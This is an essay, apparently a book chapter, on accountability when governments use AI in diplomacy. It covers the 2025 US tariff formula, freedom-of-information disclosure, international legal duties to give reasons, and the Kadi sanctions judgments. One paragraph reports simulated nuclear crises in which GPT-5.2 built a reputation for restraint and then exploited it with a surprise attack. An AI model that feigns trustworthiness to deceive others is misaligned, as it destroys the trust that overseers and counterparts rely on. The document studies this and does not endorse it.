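The best recent example of public scrutiny of a calculation in foreign policy is the tariff list that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. Nobody has established that AI had any part in it, but the example is useful because the government published its method, which let outsiders check the reasoning more closely than a speech would have allowed.

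The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) set out to find the tariff that would eliminate the American trade deficit with each country. The formula in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* is

Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

where m is what the United States imports from the country and x is what it exports there. The elasticity ε measures how strongly imports respond to their price. The pass-through φ is the share of a tariff that shows up in the import price. Imports fall when prices rise, so ε is negative, and for a country with which the United States has a deficit x − m is negative too, which makes the tariff positive. USTR set the size of ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Multiplied together they make 1, so the result is simply the deficit divided by imports. Trump then charged half of that, with a minimum of 10 per cent.

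For China, WBHM's *How much will tariffs raise prices?* gives US imports of $439 billion and a deficit of $294 billion. The formula divides the deficit by imports, which gives 67 per cent, and Trump announced a tariff of about half that, 34 per cent. On USTR's assumptions, a 67 per cent tariff would raise the price of Chinese goods by a quarter of that, or 16.75 per cent. Americans would then buy 67 per cent less, four times the price increase, which would eliminate the $294 billion deficit.

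Economists had worked out the division for themselves within hours, as Dawn's *The questionable math behind Trump's reciprocal tariffs* (2025) recounts. They could not have worked out the two parameters, 4 and 0.25, from the tariff rates, because the two cancel out. They could learn these values and the research behind them only from the published method.

Two days after the announcement, economists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, disputed the second number. USTR had cited a study by Alberto Cavallo and colleagues for its claim that little of a tariff reaches retail prices. But the formula uses the effect on import prices, and the same study had found that tariffs pass through to import prices almost completely. AEI's *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) replaced 0.25 with 0.945 and recalculated the whole list. This raises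 the product of the parameters from 1 to 3.78, so every tariff is divided by 3.78, subject to the 10 per cent minimum.

The first two rows below give the announced rates and AEI's corrections. The other two apply the same arithmetic to different assumptions.

| Size of ε | φ | Product | Tariff on Vietnam | Tariff on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 46% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 3.78 | 12.2% | 10% (about 9% before the minimum) |
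| 4 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 14.4% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 1.89 | 24.3% | 18.0% |

Later evidence supports AEI on the pass-through. In *The Incidence of Tariffs*, Gopinath and Neiman (2025), who are also co-authors of Cavallo's, estimated it at 80 per cent for the 2018–19 tariffs and 94 per cent for the 2025 tariffs, though they think the second figure is higher partly because it covers a shorter period. The last row shows that the size of the correction also depends on ε. USTR mentioned evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run but chose 4. If ε is 2, the announced tariff on Vietnam would still be too high, but by a factor of about two instead of nearly four.

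AEI didn't recommend its corrected rates. Its economists thought the formula had no basis in economic theory or trade law, because trade deficits have many causes besides trade barriers. That objection is more serious than the dispute over 0.25, and no choice of parameters would resolve it. But the dispute over 0.25 was easier to settle, since anyone could look up the study.

The critics did not get their correction, and USTR still links to the calculation. Publication gave citizens a strong argument but no forum that could make anyone answer it. Senator Raphael Warnock asked the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, whether USTR had helped to develop the formula and would fix the rates. In written answers to the US Senate (2025), Greer replied that the process behind the formula was "deliberative", that USTR had published the description on behalf of the White House, and that any changes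 would come from the president. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026 because Trump had no authority to impose them under emergency powers, as TIME (2026) reported, and not because of a disputed parameter.

### Whether a chatbot suggested the method

Within days, people began to suspect that the White House's method for calculating tariffs had come from a chatbot. *Were the White House's Tariffs Calculations Done By AI?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude all produced the same formula when asked how to calculate such tariffs. The tariff list also included Heard Island and McDonald Islands, which have no permanent human residents.

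When an interviewer asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "Did you use AI to generate this?", he answered "No. No", according to The Hill's *Lutnick says Trump tariffs on uninhabited islands prevent other countries from using*. He said the uninhabited islands were on the tariff list because "there are no countries left off", so that nobody could avoid a tariff by shipping goods through a territory without one. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* noted that the list omitted a few countries, including Russia.

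The chatbots' agreement is weak evidence that officials used one. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to work out what tariff would balance trade, so a person could easily have thought of it alone. Lutnick's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because a cabinet secretary might not know what a junior official typed into a chatbot. A record of how officials developed the formula might settle it, but Greer declined to describe that process.

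Knowing who chose 0.25 would help find the cause of the error, though it would not change the economics, since 0.25 is the wrong kind of number whoever chose it. If an official misread the study, the remedy is a better reviewer. If a chatbot supplied the parameter and nobody opened the study, other calculations from the same office may have the same fault.

Most AI-assisted advice will be harder to check than the tariffs were. When a model recommends expelling two diplomats, the government has no short formula to publish. The nearest equivalent is the prompt, the model's version, the output and the test results, and in this case the prompt includes an intercepted message.

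### Candour, delay and summaries

Officials have long argued against publishing any of this because, they say, people stop giving frank advice when they expect to read it in a newspaper. Tony Blair, whose government introduced the Freedom of Information Act, later called himself an "idiot" for doing so, partly for this reason. The release of Kyle's prompts also caused frustration among ministers, according to Savage (2025) in *The net widens Disclosure increases scope of FoI requests*.

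The argument for confidentiality is weaker for a model's output than for an official's advice. An official who expects publication may soften a warning to avoid embarrassing the minister, but a chatbot has no career to protect. The argument is stronger for the prompt. A minister who asks "what would we lose if we dropped our support for this ally?" may only be thinking aloud, but the ally would take the question seriously, so a minister who expects publication may not ask it. A ministry can rarely publish the output and keep the prompt secret, because the output usually reveals what the minister asked.

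Disclosure could push people towards channels that leave no official record. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, warns that private communication channels could undermine the Act's benefits, though he thinks the Act has mostly strengthened democracy. A commentator quoted by Eastern Eye predicted that politicians would protect themselves by moving to AI tools built by their own departments. That would be good for the public, because departmental tools keep official prompts apart from private ones, which removes the reason DSIT gave for its first refusal. A minister who moved to a personal phone instead would do much more harm.

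Kyle's case can't show whether disclosure discourages people from using AI tools. DSIT reported in April that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially at any point since July 2024. They weren't using it before the March release, so the release can't have put them off. Kyle's own questions also weren't sensitive. A ministry that wants to claim a chilling effect should use its logs to compare how staff use its tool before and after a disclosure.

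Delaying disclosure would answer much of the objection. A question about dropping an ally is dangerous to reveal during a negotiation but may be harmless five years later. But governments often keep material secret for a very long time. The Government of Canada planned to transfer intelligence records from before 1975 to its national archives by the end of 2026, and to work towards releasing later ones after a defined period. Papers released after fifty years are still useful to historians, but they come too late for most of the voters who could have removed the minister.

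Summaries of evaluations can reach the public sooner than fuller information. In April 2025, more than a year before the ruling that let it withhold information about its asylum pilots, the Home Office published a research note, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool summarised interviews with asylum seekers, and the other searched information about conditions in their countries. The Open Rights Group reported from the pilot evaluations that 9 per cent of the interview summaries were too flawed to use and that 23 per cent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' output. It used these figures to demand that the government suspend both tools and enter them in the public register.

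The summary was therefore enough to start an argument, but the department wrote it and chose what to include. A reader of the tariff method could find an error that the government hadn't noticed, which a reader of a summary can't do. If USTR had published only the sentence saying that its tariffs would balance trade, nobody outside the government could have found the 0.25 figure.

These options work better in sequence than as alternatives. On the day of the expulsion, the ministry could announce that a model had ranked the options and that the minister had made the decision. It could also report how often the model's advice had changed in tests when only the country's name changed. None of this would reveal the intercepted message. That same day, the ministry could set a later date for publishing the prompt and the output, with the message removed. To postpone publication, it would have to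 persuade someone outside the ministry who had read the file. The ministry could immediately disclose any public method or statistic that the model had relied on, such as a published estimate of trade losses, since outsiders are most likely to find a mistake in it.

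## Explaining the decision to other states

The government whose diplomats have to leave also hears the minister's announcement, and it may already know whether the charge is true. If its diplomat did offer money to a defence official, it needs no proof and will mainly want to know what the minister will do next. If somebody forged the intercepted message, the government knows the charge is false and has to guess whether the minister made a mistake or wanted a quarrel.

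### When a state owes another state its reasons

The minister doesn't have to give the other government reasons for an expulsion. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) lets a state declare a diplomat unwelcome "at any time and without having to explain its decision". The International Court of Justice explained in its 1980 judgment on Iran's seizure of the US embassy in Tehran that spying by diplomats is hard to prove and hard to tell apart from ordinary reporting, so the Convention gives the host a remedy that needs no proof. The other government can't appeal, but it can expel diplomats in return, also without explanation. A model's part in the decision doesn't change these rules, and the minister could lawfully have expelled the two diplomats on its recommendation alone.

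Some treaties require reasons, even where security is involved. In 2008 the ICJ found that France had broken a treaty with Djibouti by failing to give reasons when it refused to hand over a judicial file containing intelligence material. The court added that merely citing the treaty's security exception would not have been enough. A brief explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith, and may help the other state reword its request.

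Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it immediately to the Security Council. These reports are often short, but in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice held that the lack of one may indicate that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and the court called the evidence that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A state that relied on a model to identify its attacker would have to meet the same burden of proof.

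World trade rules allow a state to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, and governments have argued that this wording leaves the judgement entirely to them. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over Russian restrictions on goods in transit. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It also required Russia to describe its security interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine, and to show a plausible connection between them and the restrictions, and Russia did both. The United States failed a similar review of its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, but it appealed to an appellate body that had no members, which kept the rulings from taking effect.

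| Decision | What the state owes other states | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling a diplomat | Notice, without reasons | Nobody |
| Refusing help with a criminal case | Brief reasons, if a treaty requires them | The ICJ, if both states accept its jurisdiction |
| Using force in self-defence | An immediate report to the Security Council | The Council, and sometimes the ICJ |
| Restricting trade on security grounds | A plausible link to a genuine security interest | A WTO panel |

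A state can usually meet all these duties by justifying its decision, for example by giving a WTO panel plausible security reasons, without mentioning that it used an AI model.

### A model's mistake is still the state's responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when it breaches an obligation through conduct that counts as its own. Under Article 4 of the Commission's text, the conduct of any state organ counts, from a minister to a police officer. Under Article 7, it counts even if the official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions.

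Suppose the model concludes that the bribe money is in one diplomat's flat, and the police search it without consent. The Vienna Convention forbids the police to enter a diplomat's home without consent, so the state has broken it whether or not the money is there. The Commission's text doesn't mention AI, but it still covers the search, because the police carried it out and the model only supplied a reason. If the ministry instead let a model freeze bank accounts automatically, no official would have made the individual decision, but the ministry would still have chosen to act through the software. Hiring a contractor to run the model would not remove the state's responsibility, because the rules also cover companies that exercise governmental authority or act on a state's instructions.

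An unforeseen software error is unlikely to qualify as force majeure, which requires an event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. A bad recommendation doesn't make compliance impossible. Ignorance is a better defence, since some obligations depend on what the state knew. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines that it must have known were there. But if an embassy had reported such a danger and an AI summary left it out, the report would still be in the ministry's files, and a court would probably be reluctant to excuse the government for not reading it.

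The general rules on state responsibility don't require fault, although particular obligations may. Under the criminal law that applies to individuals, however, guilt usually requires intent or knowledge, so a machine's error may leave nobody to convict.

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it, repair the harm and, where the circumstances call for it, give assurances that it won't happen again. A state that doesn't know why its model failed can give only a weak assurance. The legal claim doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine erred. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, without accepting legal liability. Iran's claim would have been no weaker if the ship's computer had misidentified the aircraft and the crew had believed it.

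### Why a rival may disbelieve a true explanation

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer was that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Explanations of mistakes have the same problem. A minister who expelled two diplomats by mistake will say so, but a minister who expelled them to test a rival may say the same thing to avoid retaliation.

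Suppose the rival government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the expulsion was a mistake. It expects a minister who made a mistake to admit it 95 per cent of the time, and a minister who acted deliberately to claim a mistake 80 per cent of the time. After hearing the claim, it should put the chance of a mistake at

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

The explanation has moved the rival's estimate that the minister made a mistake by only four points. Suppose the minister also readmits the diplomats and apologises publicly, which the rival would expect from 60 per cent of ministers who had made a mistake and 10 per cent of those who had not. Starting again from 30 per cent, the estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that an explanation persuades only to the extent that a liar would be less likely to give it than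 an honest minister.

Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs by paying something at once, such as compensation, or tie its hands by making a commitment it would suffer for breaking. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop* how a public threat ties a leader's hands, since people at home may punish a leader who doesn't follow through. A public promise to have an official read the original cables before any future expulsion would work similarly, provided voters or legislators cared enough to punish a minister who broke it.

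Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives a reason for disbelief that doesn't depend on anyone's incentive to lie. People fit new information into what they already believe, and they tend to see other governments as more centralised and calculating than they are. Officials who know the confusion in their own ministry see only the finished decisions of a foreign one. They may therefore take an explanation such as "our software left out two cables" for a cover story.

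In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, had located the wrong building, and had checked the target against databases that didn't contain the embassy's current address. It sent an envoy to Beijing to explain, and later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. The Chinese government called the explanation unconvincing, and many people in China could not believe that the world's most advanced military had used an out-of-date address. A ministry that blames a language model for an error may meet the same disbelief, because the more capable a rival thinks the model is, the less believable the error becomes.

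Suspicion is sometimes justified. In one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it with a devastating surprise attack. Payne also added accidents to the games. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's move with a more escalatory one, and "only the affected player knows the escalation was accidental", according to the rule as quoted in a forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. According to its title, accidents led to strategic nuclear war twice as often as the models' own decisions did. That ratio must rest on a handful of cases, since there were only 21 games.

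### What not to reveal about the model

If a ministry tries to persuade the other government by showing how the model reached its recommendation, it could also help others deceive the ministry. In the tests on the expulsion file, either the message or the police report could sustain the recommendation without the other. If the ministry published that result, a third state that wanted to cause a quarrel would learn that one forged document could be enough, even if the ministry discounted another. A foreign intelligence service would also learn which traces to hide.

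AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that before anyone could trust an AI system with nuclear decisions, it would have to withstand opponents who manipulate its input data, which developers have found very hard to achieve. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, warns that too much openness about military AI could show malicious actors how to poison its data. Marijan distinguishes "internal transparency", which lets a military's own operators understand a system, from "external transparency" towards other states, and finds it unclear how willing even allies are to offer external transparency.

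The foreign ministry that receives the explanation may also use AI to read it. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, said on a panel that AI could have helped map the positions of 193 countries in a negotiation. A state that knows a model will summarise its diplomatic notes has a reason to write them for the model, for example by repeating the reassuring parts.

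A ministry can avoid much of this risk by explaining its standard and keeping secret which inputs the model is sensitive to. For example, saying "We expel diplomats who offer money to our officials" gives a forger nothing useful and may deter the next bribe. But stating the standard doesn't prove that the minister applied it honestly in this case, so the other government still has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

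### What a state gains by explaining

If the minister gives no reasons, the other government will guess at them. If the expulsion comes in the same week as trade talks, for example, its officials may take it for a negotiating tactic and suspend the talks. The minister could tell the other government's ambassador privately that the expulsion concerns only these two people, that no more will follow and that the talks can continue. The other government can then expel two diplomats in return and take no further action. The minister can explain this much without mentioning AI or revealing the intercepted message.

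AI's role matters more when the ministry has to admit an error. If the ministry learns a month later that the message was forged, it can say so, offer to readmit the diplomats and suggest that both governments look for the forger. Doing so confirms that the ministry reads the other government's communications. But if the ministry keeps quiet, the other government, which already knows that its diplomats were innocent, will continue to treat the expulsion as a hostile act.

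*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI might reduce misreading. Before acting, leaders could ask their own system how the adversary should respond, assuming that the adversary's AI would give similar advice. But the paper warns that such models are too easy to manipulate to be given much authority. In the tests described earlier, the advice also changed with the country and the language of the request. Two ministries could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis and get different answers, while each believed it knew what the other had been told.

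### How people react to a rival's AI

A government that blames AI for a mistake may get less forgiveness from other states than one that admits to a human mistake. The most direct evidence comes from *Algorithms and Influence*, for which Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. They were also less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. Foreign officials may not react as these experts did.

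Keeping people out of harm's way does seem to reduce retaliation. In Lin-Greenberg's war games, described in The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation*, the loss of a drone provoked milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. This is compatible with the survey result, because shooting down a drone kills no pilot, while the AI weapon in the survey had killed soldiers. A mistaken expulsion also kills nobody, so the survey may overstate the anger an expulsion would cause.

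Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically. They later gave a more cautiously worded survey to 117 members of parliament.

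| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up 0.56 points, not significant |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower; strong opposition to defying it was 20 per cent, against 10.9 | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up 1.61 points, not significant |

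A second public survey, of about 1,060 people, confirmed the effect on credibility but found no significant effect on willingness to back down. The MPs showed the reverse pattern. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought backing down would be easier to defend to voters. The results are too uneven to show that automation reliably strengthens a threat, but they suggest that a leader could gain something by claiming a machine will decide.

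The survey's respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on. In a real crisis, whether it was on would be in dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that states would have an incentive to bluff about automation to get the advantage without the danger. A government might therefore exaggerate a machine's role while making a threat, then play it down afterwards to look responsible.

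The political scientist Christopher Whyte used two simulations with military and policy professionals to compare crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid and with AI in charge. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence, according to the VCU Wilder School. When it was a tactical aid, they behaved much as in a traditional crisis. Telling another state that a model made a decision could therefore have a large effect. But foreign ministries mostly use AI as an aid, and telling another state that a model helped to prepare a decision may have little effect.

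These experiments do not cover the case a foreign ministry most needs to understand, in which a state apologises for a diplomatic act and blames an AI tool. Researchers could test it cheaply by telling officials that a rival had expelled their diplomats by mistake, varying whether an analyst or an AI model had misread the file, and asking how they would respond.

### Hotlines, incident notices and declarations

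The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline gets an explanation to the right person quickly, but it doesn't make the explanation more believable, and it works only if that person answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

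Incident agreements are meant to build trust beforehand. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes one for autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notifications and shared information to reduce the risk that a naval encounter would escalate, and Horowitz credits it with a mild effect. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about AI-enabled systems in the field and to notify each other of accidents. Horowitz expects it to work best in peacetime, but notes that a state will struggle to show that a software failure was an accident and that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. States may also fear that their disclosures will help a rival improve its own AI.

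India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022 shows how much the details of an explanation matter. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan rejected India's plan for an internal inquiry and asked for a joint one. In August India dismissed three air force officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate, so the explanation may have been good enough. But India had first blamed equipment and later blamed its officers, and a change like that gives a rival a reason to doubt the government's first explanation of any later incident.

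Foreign ministries could agree on a simpler notice for diplomatic acts. A ministry that found it had acted on false or incomplete material would promptly tell the other government which act was affected and name an official who could reverse it. It would state the cause only after establishing it. Neither side would have to reveal its model or sources.

Existing declarations on AI deal mainly with weapons. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or launching nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not rescinded the agreement. These commitments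 are worth having, but they concern the last step. Even when a person gives the order, a model could have summarised the intelligence that convinced the president that an attack was coming.

The terms are also vague. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* considers the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because it has no agreed definitions, rules or accountability mechanisms.

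### What the Manchester Compact would add

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a broader agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and India, in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

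- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Compact is mainly about the companies that build AI. As announced, it would not require a government to tell another government that it uses a model, or to explain a decision that the model influenced. The content could still change, because the British AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute said current safety methods have "significant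 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

The second and third guardrails could still help diplomats. If independent experts had already reported that a model tends to drop rare documents, a minister who blamed that fault for an expulsion could point to evidence from outside the ministry. A rival would find that harder to dismiss than the minister's word, though it would still have to believe that the ministry had used the model. Britain could also add a provision for governments to notify each other when an AI error has affected an act towards another state.

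### How to check that a human decided

Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding ban on automated nuclear launch but think compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. States won't share the source code of their launch systems, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Spies and intercepted messages may provide some evidence, and a government caught lying will find it harder to convince anyone the next time. A response within seconds can also suggest automation, but a slow one doesn't rule it out, since a state can program a delay.

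Diplomatic decisions leave written records, which a ministry could use as evidence without publishing them. On the day it expels a diplomat, for example, the ministry could combine the decision record with a long random number and compute a hash, a short string that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing even one character of the file would change the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. The ministry would give the other government only the string. If a dispute arose later, the ministry could show the record and the random number to a neutral state that both sides trusted. That state would recompute the hash, and a match would confirm that nobody had altered the record since.

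The hash would show when the record existed, but not whether it was accurate and complete. Officials could have written minutes of a discussion that never took place, or left out the model's output. They could also prepare several records and later show the most convenient one, so the procedure would have to allow only one hash per decision. The neutral state would need to question the people named in the record as well as read it.

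Even an honest record might show only that a person signed. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine. A declaration that a human had decided would be true of both officers. It would be more useful to check whether someone with the authority to say no had looked at evidence other than the model's output, and had time to do so. In the case of the two diplomats, the neutral state could ask whether the minister or an adviser had read the intercepted message itself and knew of the doubts about it. Few governments would accept that much scrutiny over an expulsion, which they may order without giving a reason, but they might accept it after shooting down an aircraft.

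## Letting affected people contest a decision

The foreign businessman whose account the ministry froze has a better chance of overturning the decision than the two diplomats, who have to leave the country regardless of what a court might think. The ministry believes he supplied the money for the bribe, but it could unfreeze his account immediately if he showed that it had the wrong man.

Foreign ministries make many decisions about identifiable people and firms, such as putting them on sanctions lists, cancelling visas on foreign policy grounds and refusing licences to export sensitive goods. An AI tool may have found the name, ranked it or summarised the file behind it, and the person or firm concerned is often best able to spot a mistake.

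### What a real challenge needs

The businessman can't object until he knows about the freeze. The ministry may reasonably freeze the account before telling him, because a warning would give him time to move the money. He then needs reasons specific enough to rebut. He can only deny an accusation that he "supported hostile activity", but if he is accused of paying €40,000 to a diplomat's company on 3 March, he can send his bank statements.

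The businessman also has to see the evidence, or have somebody see it for him. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read secret material and argue against it on the person's behalf. They generally may not talk to that person once they have read it. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this is fair only if the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The rule matters when software has confused two people with similar names, because an advocate who can't ask the businessman where he was on 3 March may never learn that he was in hospital.

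Someone independent of the officials who chose his name must then review the case, with the power to release the money. If a model contributed to the decision, the reviewer needs the decision record and a technician who can rerun the search with a different spelling.

### The Kadi judgments

The best-known challenge of this kind, brought by the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi, lasted almost twelve years. In October 2001 the US Treasury named him as a supporter of terrorism. Five days later, at American request, a UN Security Council committee added him to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU then froze his assets. He received no evidence and had no hearing.

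In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. It ruled that EU courts must review all EU acts against fundamental rights, including those that carry out Security Council resolutions. The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's summary of reasons, received his comments and kept him on the list without having seen any evidence beyond that summary.

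Kadi sued again, and in its 2013 judgment the court set out what the EU must do. The authority has to disclose at least the summary of reasons, let the person answer it, and examine carefully and impartially whether the reasons are well founded. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that EU institutions therefore can't adopt a UN listing without checking it. The reasons must be "individual, specific and concrete", and if the person challenges them in court, the authority has to prove them.

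The authority can't use secrecy to withhold evidence from the judges, who can ask for confidential material and decide whether the person may see it or should get a summary. If the authority doesn't produce the evidence, the judges decide on what they have and disregard any reason it can't support. They uphold a listing if at least one reason is specific, proven and sufficient on its own, even if all the others fail. The UN had given five reasons for listing Kadi, and the judges rejected all of them.

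| Reason given | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| He helped to found and run a charity with links to al-Qaeda | Specific, but nobody produced evidence of the links |
| In 1992 he hired a man who allegedly had dealings with Osama bin Laden | Specific, but too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008 |
| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia | Specific, but nobody produced evidence that the statement was accurate |
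| People may have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares | Specific, but without supporting evidence |
| Firms he owned in Albania passed money to extremists | Too vague, with no firms, dates or recipients |

The judges found that the EU had not proved its case against Kadi, which it could hardly have done with only a summary. They did not find that he was innocent. A year earlier, the American judge who read the classified file in *Kadi v. Geithner* had upheld the US freeze. The European judgment came too late to release any money, because the UN and the EU had both removed Kadi's name from their sanctions lists in October 2012, but the court considered that a ruling could still restore a person's reputation.

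### The UN Ombudsperson

Kadi was removed from the UN list after a request to the Ombudsperson. The Security Council created this office in 2009 for people on its al-Qaeda list, which now also covers ISIS. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the person and reports to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or a member refers it to the Security Council. There, any of the five permanent members can veto the removal.

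According to the United Nations (2024), the committee had decided 102 cases through this process. It granted 71 requests and denied 31, removing 66 people and 28 organisations from its list. A success rate of 70 per cent is high for any appeal. Some of the successful petitioners may have been listed correctly at first, because the Ombudsperson asks whether the listing is justified now, and they may have changed since the committee listed them.

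Requests may also be getting harder to win. Of the first 88 cases, 65 succeeded (United Nations, 2021), but only 6 of the next 14 did. Fourteen cases are too few to establish a trend, and the people with the strongest claims may have applied first.

The Ombudsperson can't order a government to hand over intelligence, and so would have trouble investigating an AI match if the state that ran the tool kept the logs to itself. Kadi complained that petitioners may not learn which state proposed their names. In one case, a government said it would prevent the Ombudsperson from meeting the petitioner in person, so they had to talk by video. People on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use the Ombudsperson's office and have to apply through an administrative channel called the Focal Point.

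### A listing that began with an AI match

Suppose the ministry's country belongs to the EU and proposes the businessman, Daniel Marin, for an EU sanctions list. The bank transfer in the file names the payer only as "D. Marin". An AI tool compared that name with the names of 500,000 people in company registers and returned him with a score of 94 per cent.

The score measures how similar the two names are, which is very different from a 94 per cent chance that he made the payment. Suppose the tool finds the right person 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags one person in 10,000. Searching 500,000 people would then produce about 50 wrong names and, assuming that the payer is in the registers, 0.95 of a right one on average. The chance that any one flagged person is the payer, before anyone looks at other evidence, is

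0.95 / (0.95 + 50) ≈ 0.02

If the bank's record of the payer includes a date of birth and it matches Marin's, the expected number of wrong matches falls from 50 to 0.0025, because two unrelated adults share a full date of birth only about once in 20,000 times. The chance that he is the payer then rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.0025), or more than 99 per cent. An official could check this in a few minutes, and the listing may depend on whether anyone did.

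The Kadi tests would probably treat the ministry's draft reasons as follows.

| Draft reason | How an EU court would probably treat it | What would save it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-supported analysis links him to hostile activity" | Reject it as too vague | The payment, its date and the recipient |
| "The system matched him to the payer with a score of 94 per cent" | Find that it proves only a similar name | A date of birth or signature held by the bank |
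| "On 3 March he paid €40,000 to the diplomat's company" | Accept it as specific, but require proof if he denies it | The bank record, which the judges can read in secret |
| "In 2009 he employed the diplomat's cousin" | Find it too old to justify a listing alone | Evidence of a recent connection |

The use of AI wouldn't by itself invalidate the listing. If an official had confirmed the payment from the bank's records, that reason alone could be enough to uphold the listing, however poor the original search was. A listing can also begin with a suspicion, as the court accepted in Kadi's case, provided the authority can justify the suspicion when the listed person challenges it.

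The ministry would find its decision harder to defend if the match came from an ally that refused to share the bank record, or from a supplier that had deleted its logs. Like the Commission in 2013, it would then have an allegation and no evidence to support it. Because a ministry can lose the case without a decision record, the Kadi rules give it a stronger reason to keep one than most archive rules do.

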